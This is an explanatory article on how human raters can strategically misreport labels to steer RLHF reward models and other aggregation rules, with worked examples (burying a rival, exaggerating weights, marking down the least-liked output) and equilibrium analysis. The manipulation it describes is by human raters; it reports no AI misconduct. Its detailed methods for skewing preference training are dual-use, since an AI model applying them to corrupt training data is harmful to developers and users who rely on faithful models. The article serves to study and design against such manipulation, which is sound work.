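# Learning a single model from disagreeing human raters who may strategically misreport their labels

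## What is the problem of learning one model from raters who disagree and may not be honest?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. Raters label, rate or compare examples of what a system might produce, and a training procedure uses their judgments to produce one model for everybody. (Research papers also call raters labelers, annotators, workers, agents or voters.) Raters often want different things from the model. A rater who cares how the model turns out and has some idea how the developer will combine the answers may answer falsely to pull the model closer to what they want.

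Economists encountered the same problem in elections and in dividing shared costs long before language models existed. Much of the theory here comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that self-interested people will follow honestly, and from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

### From labels to a model

In the simplest case, several raters each give the same item a score, such as 1 to 5, or a yes-or-no judgment, such as a thumbs-up. The developer combines these judgments into one target, perhaps the average score or the majority verdict, and the model learns to predict that target from the item's content.

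Developers of language models mostly use comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A rater therefore sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some early interfaces offered eight grades of preference, but the developers still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training on it. Professional workforces now produce most of this data for the popular models, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000.

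Training on such comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and collects comparisons of its responses. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores any response, so that the preferred response in each comparison tends to score higher than the other. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

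The fitting step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting works out the scores from the raters' choices. If raters pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put A about one point ahead.

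The same 73% could come from 100 raters who all lean mildly towards A and sometimes waver, or from 73 who are firmly for A and 27 who are firmly against it. The reward model gets the same one-point gap either way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in general, the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting one reward model amounts to an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns everybody's reports into one model, whether or not the developer thought of it that way.

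A rater who can shift a score slightly may shift the trained model's behaviour a lot. In the last step, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. In the idealised case, the trained model produces response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for that response, $r(y)$ is the response's score, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $\beta = 10$, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 20.

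RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. AI-written labels have also replaced some human labels, in proportions that companies mostly keep private. But companies still use human preferences in training. Microsoft AI (2026) lists "human preference and safety signals" among the things its MAI-Thinking-1 model learns to follow, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on both human and synthetic rewards.

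### Five reasons why labels differ

Two raters may honestly disagree about whether a response is safe. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM dataset, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries were subjective and depended on context. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews studies in which raters' judgments of toxicity correlated with their political and racial attitudes. More careful labelling would not remove such differences.

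Raters also disagree because of random error, such as when their attention slips or the guidelines are unclear. One experiment that Xu and Jurgens cite found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies error as noise, which a developer should fix, and differences of belief and experience as signal, which a developer should record and study.

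Low-effort labeling looks similar in the data but has a different cause. A tired or hurried rater picks whatever seems acceptable. In the extreme case, the label reflects no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) takes this possibility seriously, but the standard pipeline does not account for it.

A strategic misreport is a false label that a rater gives on purpose, to shift the trained model in their favour or to increase their own pay or influence. The rater may have paid close attention and formed a clear opinion, but gives a label that doesn't match it.

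Sabotage is also deliberate, but the saboteur wants to do damage. Research on sabotage usually assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and can do anything with it, and examines how bad the result can get. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes that research from its own approach, which gives each rater a goal and models what the rater would do to reach it. The difference matters in practice because a developer may be able to get honest labels from such a rater by making honesty serve the rater's goal, but this won't work on someone who wants the model to fail.

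A single label is rarely enough to distinguish low effort from strategic misreporting. A worker who clicks at random to finish sooner is saving effort, while one who works out which answers pass the quality check and gives those is misreporting strategically.

### Why strategic misreporting needs its own theory

Collecting more labels will average out random error, and repeating questions will catch a good deal of carelessness. In both cases, the developer can assume that raters will keep labeling the same way while the method is improved. But strategic raters choose their labels based on the aggregation rule, so changing the rule also changes the data.

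The clothing retailer Zara had a similar problem with its demand forecasts, which drew on shipment requests from store managers. When popular items were scarce, managers often inflated their requests (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*). If head office responded by cutting every request by a third, managers would have a reason to ask for 50% more. The same paper cites a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, than under a method designed to resist manipulation.

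Labels collected under an old aggregation rule are a poor guide to how a new one would perform. A developer can rerun last year's dataset through a different aggregation method, but if some raters had shaped their answers to the old method, they would have answered differently under the new one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that raters become strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". Raters who don't know how a developer combines their answers will find it harder to misreport strategically, though secrecy is a weak safeguard if they can watch how the model changes.

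Even honest raters do not guarantee a representative model. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) kept every label truthful but let the organiser use raters' past judgments to choose who judged which items. Each rater's workload and the number of raters per item stayed the same. On one split of a chatbot-safety dataset, where 104 people judged three responses each, the resulting model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when assignments ignored past judgments. On another split the rate rose only from 0 to 5%, so the effect depends heavily on the data. Rules that give raters an incentive to be honest would not prevent this manipulation, because it comes from the organiser.

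### Three raters and one number

A small example shows how a lie works. Three raters must set one number for a model, such as how cautious it should be, on an unbounded scale. Their ideal values are 2, 5 and 8. The developer uses the mean of their reports, which is 5 if all three are honest.

The rater who wants 8 can get exactly that model by reporting 17 instead. If the other two report honestly, their reports add up to 7, so the total becomes 24 and the mean becomes 8. The other two end up 6 and 3 points from their ideals, instead of 3 and 0. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe self-serving misreports as a harm that the liar imposes on others.

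The rater who wants 2 can respond by reporting −16, which brings the mean back down to 2, and the rater who wants 8 can then report 35. On an open scale, this escalation can continue indefinitely. A closed scale limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove the motive for it. If reports can't go above 10, the rater who wants 8 reports 10 and gets a mean of about 5.7.

If the developer instead takes the median, the middle report, honest reports again give 5. If the third rater reports 17 instead of 8, the median of 2, 5 and 17 is still 5. With the other reports at 2 and 5, the third rater can only move the result within the range from 2 to 5. An honest report already gives 5, the point in that range closest to 8, and a report below 5 would move the result further away, so the third rater cannot gain by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median has this property with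 far more than three raters, provided each has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side.

Protecting against misreporting can make the result fit the raters' ideals less well. If the ideals were 2, 5 and 14, the mean would be 7 and the median 5. The squared distances from the ideals would add up to 78 for the mean and 90 for the median. Huang and colleagues call the worst-case loss of this kind the price of strategyproofness.

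### The terms in symbols

Rater $i$ has true preferences $t_i$ and reports $s_i$. With $n$ raters, an aggregation rule $f$ produces the model $m = f(s_1, \dots, s_n)$. The utility $u_i(m)$ measures how good that model is by rater $i$'s true preferences. In work on RLHF, it is usually the average score that the rater's true reward function would give the model's responses.

Social welfare is the average of these utilities (some papers use the sum):

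$$W(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(m).$$

The welfare ratio divides what a rule achieves by the best that any available model could achieve:

$$\alpha = \frac{W(m)}{\max_{m'} W(m')}.$$

Suppose each of the three raters has a utility of 10 minus the distance between the model and their ideal. The honest result of 5 gives utilities of 7, 10 and 7, for an average of 8, which is the highest possible. After the successful lie, the utilities are 4, 7 and 10, the average is 7, and the welfare ratio is 7/8 = 0.875. This ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. If utility were 20 minus the distance, the same lie would give a ratio of 0.94. Differences in welfare don't depend on the starting point, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use the difference for most of their results and treat the ratio as secondary.

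A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every rater $i$, every true preference $t_i$, every false report $s_i$, and every set of reports $s_{-i}$ from the others,

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, s_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(s_i, s_{-i})\big).$$

If the rule uses randomness, or if raters' choices are partly random as in the Bradley–Terry model, strategyproofness compares the expected utilities of honest reporting and misreporting. The standard is demanding because it must hold even when other raters lie, but it means that raters don't need to predict what the others will do. A rule is approximately strategyproof if a rater can gain at most a small stated amount $\varepsilon$ by misreporting. The mean on an open scale fails even this weaker test, because the gain from lying grows with the distance between the rater's ideal and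 the honest mean.

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. A developer who sets the number to 5 and ignores all the reports has a strategyproof rule and quite possibly a bad model. Achieving both honesty and high welfare is hard, and impossibility theorems show that in general no rule fully achieves both.

### What a rater may be after

The discussion so far assumes that raters want a particular model. This is the central case in the theory, and it fits people who will use the model or who have a cause that it could help or hurt. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume more specifically that raters care about how the finished model behaves, regardless of the intermediate reward model. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar kind of rater, who wants the model to be accurate about their own case and does not mind if it gets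 worse for everyone else. The remedy for raters like these is to use a different aggregation rule or to charge them for their influence.

A paid contractor who never uses the finished product may not care about it, so pay is a more likely motive for misreporting. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed the demographics, experience or devices that would get them into better-paid work. Switching from the mean to the median doesn't remove this motive, because the worker's reward never depended on the model. The payment rule, which is the formula for what each rater pays or receives given everyone's reports, has to change.

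Many platforms collect feedback repeatedly and give more weight to raters with a good record, so a rater who wants influence over later rounds may distort an answer now. Hao and Duan give the example of "wet bias", in which a weather forecaster overstates the chance of rain to gain weight in a platform's combined forecast, though forecasters could have other reasons for erring towards rain. Their remedy adjusts each rater's weight by accuracy once the true answer is known. Sensors in the pavement can later show how congested a road was, but no later measurement shows how blunt a chatbot should be.

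## How can a single rater gain by misreporting to current preference-training methods?

In the example of three raters and one number, a rater could report any number. Preference training usually gives raters far fewer options, because they see two responses and pick one, but they can still gain by lying. A rater can vote against a strong rival to their favorite response even when it is paired with a worse one, or answer every question as a person with more extreme tastes would. Which lie works depends on how the developer combines the answers.

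### Burying a rival

In the standard method, the developer pools all raters' comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another randomly chosen output. It depends only on the output's position in each rater's ranking, not on how strongly the rater feels.

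The proof is short. Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the match with the data. Halpern and colleagues show that, at that point, each output's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate. With $m$ outputs, and counting an output's comparison with itself as a tie,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

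Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on ranking tournament players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied that result to RLHF, where it describes what happens when raters want different things.

The result is exact only under idealised conditions. The developer needs unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score, independently of the others. The reward model must also be trained without information about which rater gave which label. If some outputs come up more often than others, a version of the result still holds, with each rival output weighted by how often it appears.

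Suppose five raters each compare every pair among three outputs. Three prefer B to A and A to C. The other two prefer A to B and B to C. If everyone is honest, B wins 8 comparisons and A wins 7. The two supporters of A can put A ahead by claiming to prefer C to B.

| Comparison | Honest reports | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 5–0 | A wins 5–0 |
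| B against C | B wins 5–0 | B wins 3–2 |
| Comparisons won | B 8, A 7, C 0 | A 7, B 6, C 2 |

The lie gives A no extra votes but takes two away from B, which is enough for A to win. Voting theorists call this burying. If only one of the two raters lies, A and B tie at 7, so even a single rater gains by lying.

In the fitted scores, B leads A by about 0.41 points when all raters report honestly, but the lie puts A ahead by about 0.31, even though three of the five raters still pick B over A. The reward model now predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, compared with 40% in the data. It gets this comparison wrong because it gives each output a single score, and B's score must also reflect its new losses to C. Further training then magnifies the error. If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and $\beta$ is 10 as before, the odds go from about 58 to 1 in favour of B to about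 21 to 1 in favour of A.

Burying works because a comparison records which output a rater prefers but not by how much. A rater who strongly wants A to beat B has only one honest vote to cast against B. Falsely ranking C above B adds a second. If A and B were the only outputs, burying would be impossible, and each rater would do best by answering honestly.

More outputs give the liar more places to hide a rival. Suppose a share $m$ of raters prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and all of them rank $k$ other outputs below both. If the minority reports B as the worst output of all, A wins whenever

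$$m > \frac{1}{k+2}.$$

To put A ahead of B, the minority must be more than a third of the raters when there is one other output, but one rater in a hundred is enough when there are 100 others. Such a small minority can succeed because A is already everybody's first or second choice and therefore only just behind B. An output that most raters dislike would need far more raters to misreport in its favor.

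Burying can improve the overall outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Say 80% of the raters have this preference. If everybody ranks four other kinds of content below both the grant and the majority's favourite content, the remaining 20% can bring the grant back by burying that favourite. Average welfare would go up, because the information matters a lot to poorer students and bothers the others only slightly. But the developer would still have learned something false about what the poorer students think of the other content.

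Real reward models meet the conditions only roughly. In a small synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed the Borda count closely. But a reward model for language must score responses it has never seen, so the same parameters determine the scores of many responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can therefore violate even the most basic guarantee of Borda count, by scoring one response below another when every rater prefers the first. Because the parameters are shared, a false label about B and C may also change the scores of similar responses, which makes the effect of a lie harder to predict, though not necessarily smaller.

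Some developers first reduce each pair to a majority verdict and then fit the reward model to the verdicts. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The burying lie fails with the same five raters, because B still beats both A and C by 3 to 2. It can work if one of B's three supporters instead ranks C first, B second and A third. The lie then reverses the contest between B and C, leaving every output with one win. A keen supporter of A would prefer this three-way tie to a certain win for B.

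### Exaggerating one's tastes

Pooling hides who gave which label, so a developer might instead fit a separate reward function for each rater and train the model to maximise their sum. Zhong and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two raters and two outputs to show that this method is not strategyproof.

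In their model, each output has a list of features, and each rater has a weight for every feature. A rater's reward for an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. We can call the two features in this example brevity and warmth. One rater cares only about brevity, with weights $(1, 0)$, and the other only about warmth, with weights $(0, 1)$. Output a has features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and output b has $(3/4, 0)$, so b is briefer but has no warmth.

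| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the brevity rater | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True reward of the warmth rater | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Reward the brevity rater claims with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total the developer sees after the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the developer trains a model that produces a, and the brevity rater gets 1/2. If that rater reports weights of $(1, -1)$, pretending to dislike warmth when they are indifferent to it, the developer chooses b. The brevity rater's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the warmth rater's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. Any reported weight on warmth below −1/2 gives the same result.

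Raters express their weights through their choices, and Kleine Buening and colleagues model the liar as someone who answers every question the way a person with the false weights would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest brevity rater picks b over a with probability 0.56, and the liar does so with probability 0.68. A handful of labels is too few to detect this difference.

Rescaling every rater's weights to the same length stops raters from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers, but it doesn't prevent the manipulation in this example. Rescaled to length 1, the false weights become about $(0.71, -0.71)$, and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50, because the lie changes the direction of the weights as well as their size.

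The warmth rater can respond by pretending to dislike brevity. With reported weights of $(-1, 1)$ against the liar's $(1, -1)$, the two outputs tie at zero, and each rater now has a reason to exaggerate further. The mean led to the same escalation with three raters and one number, because adding reward functions differs from averaging them only in scale.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the model whose worst-off rater does as well as possible, so that a majority can't simply outvote a minority. The brevity rater can gain under this method with the same lie. Suppose the other rater now values brevity and warmth equally, with weights $(1/2, 1/2)$. Output a gives both raters 1/2. Output b gives the brevity rater 3/4 and the other rater 3/8. The worst-off rater gets 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b, so honest reports lead the developer to choose a. If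 the brevity rater reports $(1, -1)$, their reported reward from a falls to 0. The lowest reported reward is then 0 under a and 3/8 under b, so the developer chooses b.

A rule that favours whoever appears worst off gives raters a reason to appear worse off than they are. The liar's welfare again rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Total welfare also rises this time, from 1 to 9/8, but the rater who is really worst off, whom the method was meant to protect, drops from 1/2 to 3/8.

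Both examples simplify training by assuming that the developer estimates the reported weights perfectly, picks a single output, and applies no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding the penalty makes the change in output less abrupt, but the rater still gains by lying. If the starting model is equally likely to produce a and b, and $\beta$ is 10 and applies to the summed rewards, the first lie raises the chance of b from about 8% to 92%, which raises the brevity rater's expected reward from 0.52 to 0.73.

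### How bad one liar can make things

In these examples the lie did limited harm. But Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove, using a feature that nobody cares about, that one liar among any number of raters can push total welfare almost to zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare.

In a version with eleven raters, no rater's weight vector may be longer than 10. Ten raters care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about puns, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. Output a is almost pure accuracy (0.9999). Output b has no accuracy, some punning (0.01) and many bullet points (0.99995). If everyone is honest, the total reward is 9.999 for a and 0.01 for b, so the developer trains a model that produces a.

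The pun lover now reports a weight of 10 on bullet points and nothing else. This raises the reported total for b to 9.9995, just above the 9.9990 for a. The developer therefore trains the model on b, and true welfare falls from 9.999 to 0.01. The pun lover, who previously got nothing, gets all of that 0.01. Making the trace of punning smaller can bring total welfare arbitrarily close to zero.

This case is very contrived. The ten honest raters use only a tenth of the strength that the rules allow, while the liar uses all of it, so the liar can match the other ten combined. Output b has to consist almost entirely of something worthless, and contain slightly more of it than a has of accuracy. There are only two outputs, so the developer can't choose a sensible one with plenty of bullet points. The liar also makes the model much worse for everyone else to gain only 0.01, which hardly seems worth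 the effort.

Small changes to the method would also weaken the attack. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length defeats it, because the ten accurate raters then outweigh the liar by ten to one. With the ordinary drift penalty, a model that started out producing a and b about equally often would still do so after training, because a lead of 0.0005 is so small. Welfare would then fall by half instead of to zero.

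The choice of feature also matters in realistic cases. If a rater exaggerates their view on accuracy, the labels of everyone else who has a view on accuracy can offset the exaggeration. When the other raters ignore a feature, their labels don't offset a false report about it, so the report has its full effect. A rater can therefore move the model easily by misreporting on such a feature, if it happens to distinguish an output they like from one they don't.

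### Marking down the output one likes least

All of the cases above depend on particular preferences, so they show that the methods aren't strategyproof, but not how often a rater could gain by lying. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to answering that question in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, where they conclude that a rater could nearly always gain.

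The raters in their model are groups, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a language model. Each group tells the developer how many members it has and submits a complete reward model. The developer trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The scores in each reward model can't be negative and must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1, so a group can't gain influence by multiplying all of its scores by ten.

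Sun and colleagues prove that a group can do strictly better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever the other groups report, if it doesn't like all outputs equally and its least-liked output has a true score above zero. The group only has to report a lower score for that output. When the scores must add up to 1, it moves those points to its favourite output.

The reason is clear in the version where the top score is 1. If a group lowers the reported score of its worst output, the trained model becomes less likely to produce that output and more likely to produce each of the others. The group gains because the others are all at least as good for it, and some are better. The other groups' reports affect the size of the gain but can't turn it into a loss.

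For instance, suppose a group's true scores for three outputs are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and honest reports would lead to a model that produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, giving the group an average reward of 0.72. If the group instead reports 0 for the last output, and training is strong enough for this to cut that output's odds against the others to 37% of their value under honest reporting, the model produces the outputs about 57%, 34% and 8% of the time. The group's average reward rises to about 0.80.

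A group whose least-liked output already has a score of 0 can't mark it down any further. It can still lie about the outputs in the middle. Sun and colleagues give a formula that shows which way to lie, and with the usual drift penalty (known as KL divergence) the formula becomes very simple when the top score is 1:

$$t(z) = \frac{r_i(z) - v_i}{\lambda}.$$

Here $r_i(z)$ is the group's true score for output $z$, $v_i$ is the group's average true score for the trained model's outputs, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The group gains by overstating an output's score when $t(z)$ is positive, meaning the output is better for the group than the model's average, and by understating it when $t(z)$ is negative.

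Honesty can be optimal only if the group's true scores are all 0 or 1, so that no outputs are in the middle, or if every output in the middle has exactly the average value, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The conditions for gaining by misreporting are somewhat stricter when scores must add up to 1, but Sun and colleagues argue that groups would usually meet those too.

The formula also shows how much exaggeration benefits the group. Overstating the score of a better-than-average output raises the group's average reward, but never above that output's true score, so the group gains by raising the reported score all the way to the maximum. By the same argument, it gains by lowering the score of a worse-than-average output to the minimum. The group's best report therefore gives every output either a 1 or a 0. A developer who asked for graded scores would get only approvals and rejections,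 and couldn't tell whether the group really thinks in those terms or has learned to answer that way.

The theorems assume that groups submit whole reward models, and Sun and colleagues leave the case where they submit only comparisons to future work. The same kind of exaggeration is possible with comparisons, because a rater who would honestly pick a disliked response 27% of the time can instead never pick it. Sun and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to maximise welfare has to charge the groups for their influence, and most of their paper is about how to set the charges.

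### What the liar has to know

A rater can lie by marking down their least-liked output without knowing anything about the other raters. They need to know only their own preferences and roughly how the developer combines the reports. Sun and colleagues point out that the same is true of an even cruder lie, a group overstating its size.

Lying profitably about outputs in the middle takes a little more information. The rater has to judge whether an output is better or worse than what the finished model will give them on average, which depends on everyone else's reports. Suppose a group's true scores for three outputs are 1, 0.6 and 0. The group benefits from understating the middle output if the model will give it an average score of 0.68, but from overstating it if other groups will lower that average to 0.4. A rater who has used the current version of the model may be able to guess which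 case applies.

Burying requires some knowledge of how the other raters vote. A's supporters have to know that B is the output to beat and that C is too unpopular to win. If they misjudge this, they can end up worse off. Suppose that two of the other three raters prefer B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to B and B to A. Honest reports give B 7 wins and the other two outputs 4 each. If A's two supporters bury B, then C, the output they like least, wins with 6, while B gets 5 and A still has 4.

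Burying also fails if the other side does it. In the original example, B's three supporters could rank A last in return. B would then win with 6 points, and C would come second with 5, ahead of A.

The brevity rater takes a similar risk. Pretending to dislike warmth helps only if the other rater cares enough about warmth to make output a win. If the warmth rater's weight were 0.2 instead of 1, honest reports would already lead to b, the brevity rater's favourite. If there were also a long-winded, cold output c, with features $(0.1, -1)$, the lie would make c win with a reported total of 0.9 against 0.75 for b, and the liar's true reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.1.

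Under MaxMin-RLHF, the liar has to be confident that no one else will look worse off under b than the liar pretends to be under a. The bullet-point attack requires the most knowledge, because the pun lover has to know which feature everyone ignores, which output contains a lot of it, and what the other ten raters' weights add up to. An error of one part in ten thousand in that sum would make the lie fail.

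## How far does strategic rating distort results, in theory and in practice?

In most of the cases above, one rater or a small group lied and the others told the truth. If every rater cares about the result and knows how the developer combines the reports, they may all start lying and then respond to each other's lies. This escalation has no end on an open scale, but on a closed scale it stops at a point that simple arithmetic can find.

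### Five raters on a closed scale

Suppose five raters each report a number between 0 and 1, such as how cautious a model should be, and the developer uses the mean. Their ideals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. If they all report honestly, the mean is 0.5, which is too high for three of them and too low for the other two.

The rater who wants 0.3 would have to report −0.7 to get it. The scale stops at 0, so they report 0, and the mean drops to 0.44. The rater who wants 0.9 then reports 1, which raises the mean to 0.46. The raters who want 0.2 and 0.1 then report 0 as well, and the mean falls to 0.42 and then 0.4. The rater who wants 1.0 was already reporting 1.

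| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (and honest report) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Final report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

At this point nobody can gain by changing their own report. Three raters would like a lower number but can't report less than 0, and two would like a higher one but can't report more than 1. Game theorists call such a set of reports a Nash equilibrium. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, credit Renault and Trannoy with proving that this averaging game always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same result. If the raters' ideals are $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the result is

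$$m^* = \text{median}\left(t_1, \dots, t_n,\; 0, \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \dots, 1\right).$$

For the five raters, this is 0.4, the middle of the eleven numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1.

The formula includes the extra numbers because raters exaggerate. If every rater reports either 0 or 1, the mean is the share who report 1, so with five raters it must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The mean settles where it equals the share of raters who want a higher result. For example, it settles at 0.4 if two of the five raters want a result above 0.4. If the result equals a rater's ideal, that rater instead reports whatever value keeps it there.

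Whether the lying made the result worse depends on how distance from the five ideals is measured. The squared distances add up to 0.70 at the honest mean, 0.75 at the equilibrium and 0.90 at the median of the honest reports, which is 0.3. By this measure, the equilibrium is better than the median, even though it averages four lies with one honest report and the median rule would have kept everyone honest. Plain distances give the opposite order, with totals of 1.8 for the honest mean, 1.7 for the equilibrium and 1.6 for the median.

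### What the developer can no longer see

The damage to the data is much clearer. Suppose five raters nearly agree, with ideals of 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0.45, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.49, the same as if they had reported honestly. But the individual reports suggest two opposed groups and one moderate, when the real views all lie within 0.08 of each other. A developer who used these reports to decide which questions are controversial, or to train separate models for separate groups, would be badly misled.

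Once everyone exaggerates, the reports also no longer show how far apart the raters are, and the result depends only on how many are on each side. In the first example, if the three raters with low ideals all wanted 0.38, the result would still be 0.4, although the honest mean would rise to 0.61. If instead the two raters with high ideals both wanted 0.45, the result would again be 0.4, but the honest mean would be 0.30.

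Raters who report honestly lose influence to those who don't. Suppose three raters want 0.4 and two want 0.6, so honest reports average 0.48. If only the two lie, each can report 0.9 and raise the mean to 0.6, exactly what they want, even though they are outnumbered. If the other three then lie too, the mean falls to 0.4, the value they want. The developer cannot tell from reports of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 that the two high ones are exaggerated.

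A coarse scale can sometimes keep raters honest. Hossain and Shah describe two raters with ideals of 0.4 and 0.5 who end up reporting 0 and 1 on a continuous scale. If each could report only 0, 1 or their true ideal, neither would gain by lying. If the first rater reported 0, for example, the mean would move from 0.45 to 0.25, which is further from 0.4. This protection weakens in larger groups. With 100 raters, one report can't move the mean by more than 0.01, so a rater has little reason to worry about overshooting.

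### From one number to a fitted model

A trained model gives different outputs for different inputs, so a single number is only a starting point. Hossain and Shah extend the analysis to linear regression, where each person supplies one example with public features and a private label between 0 and 1, and the developer fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) through the labels. Each person wants the prediction for their own example to be close to their true label. The developer chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

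$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - \beta^\top x_i|^p + R(\beta),$$

where $s_i$ is the reported label, $x_i$ the features, $p$ any power above 1, and $R$ an optional penalty on the coefficients, which must be convex. With $p = 2$ and no penalty, this is ordinary least squares.

None of these rules is strategyproof. Raising a reported label always raises the prediction for that example, so a rater whose prediction is too low can improve it by reporting a slightly higher label, unless they are already reporting the top of the scale. Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium exists and that all equilibria give the same fitted line. In equilibrium, as with the mean, every strategic rater either gets the prediction they want or reports one end of the scale.

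Hossain and Shah also prove that some strategyproof rule would produce, from honest labels, the same line that strategic reporting produces. In principle, a developer could ask for honest labels, compute the line that misreporting would have led to, and use that. The result would be no better, but the developer would learn what the raters think. The formula above does this for the mean. Nobody has such a formula for regression, so Hossain and Shah find the equilibrium by simulating raters who take turns adjusting their reports. Under least squares, this process can in some cases continue forever without quite reaching the equilibrium, though it always settled in their experiments.

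The choice of power changes how much influence misreporting raters have. For the five raters with ideals from 0.1 to 1.0, the equilibrium is about 0.31 with a power of 1.5, 0.4 with a power of 2, and 0.47 with a power of 4. Higher powers put more weight on the reports furthest from the result, so raters gain more by exaggerating. At a power of 1, the rule becomes the median, and raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

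In the theoretical worst case, when $n$ raters set one number, strategic reports make the total squared error about $n$ times what it would be under honest reporting, even if only one rater lies. For regression without a penalty, this ratio has no upper bound.

But these ratios become large because the honest fit has so little error. Suppose 99 raters want 1 and one wants 0.99. The honest mean is 0.9999. If the last rater reports 0, the mean moves to exactly 0.99 and the total squared error is multiplied by 100. Everyone else is now 0.01 away from their ideal, which few people would notice. Hossain and Shah's example for regression has four raters, two at the ends of the line and two close together in the middle. If the middle two are 0.1 apart, lying multiplies the squared error by 101, but the predictions for the two raters at the ends are off by only about 0.05. As the middle two move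 closer together, the ratio grows without limit while the error shrinks towards zero.

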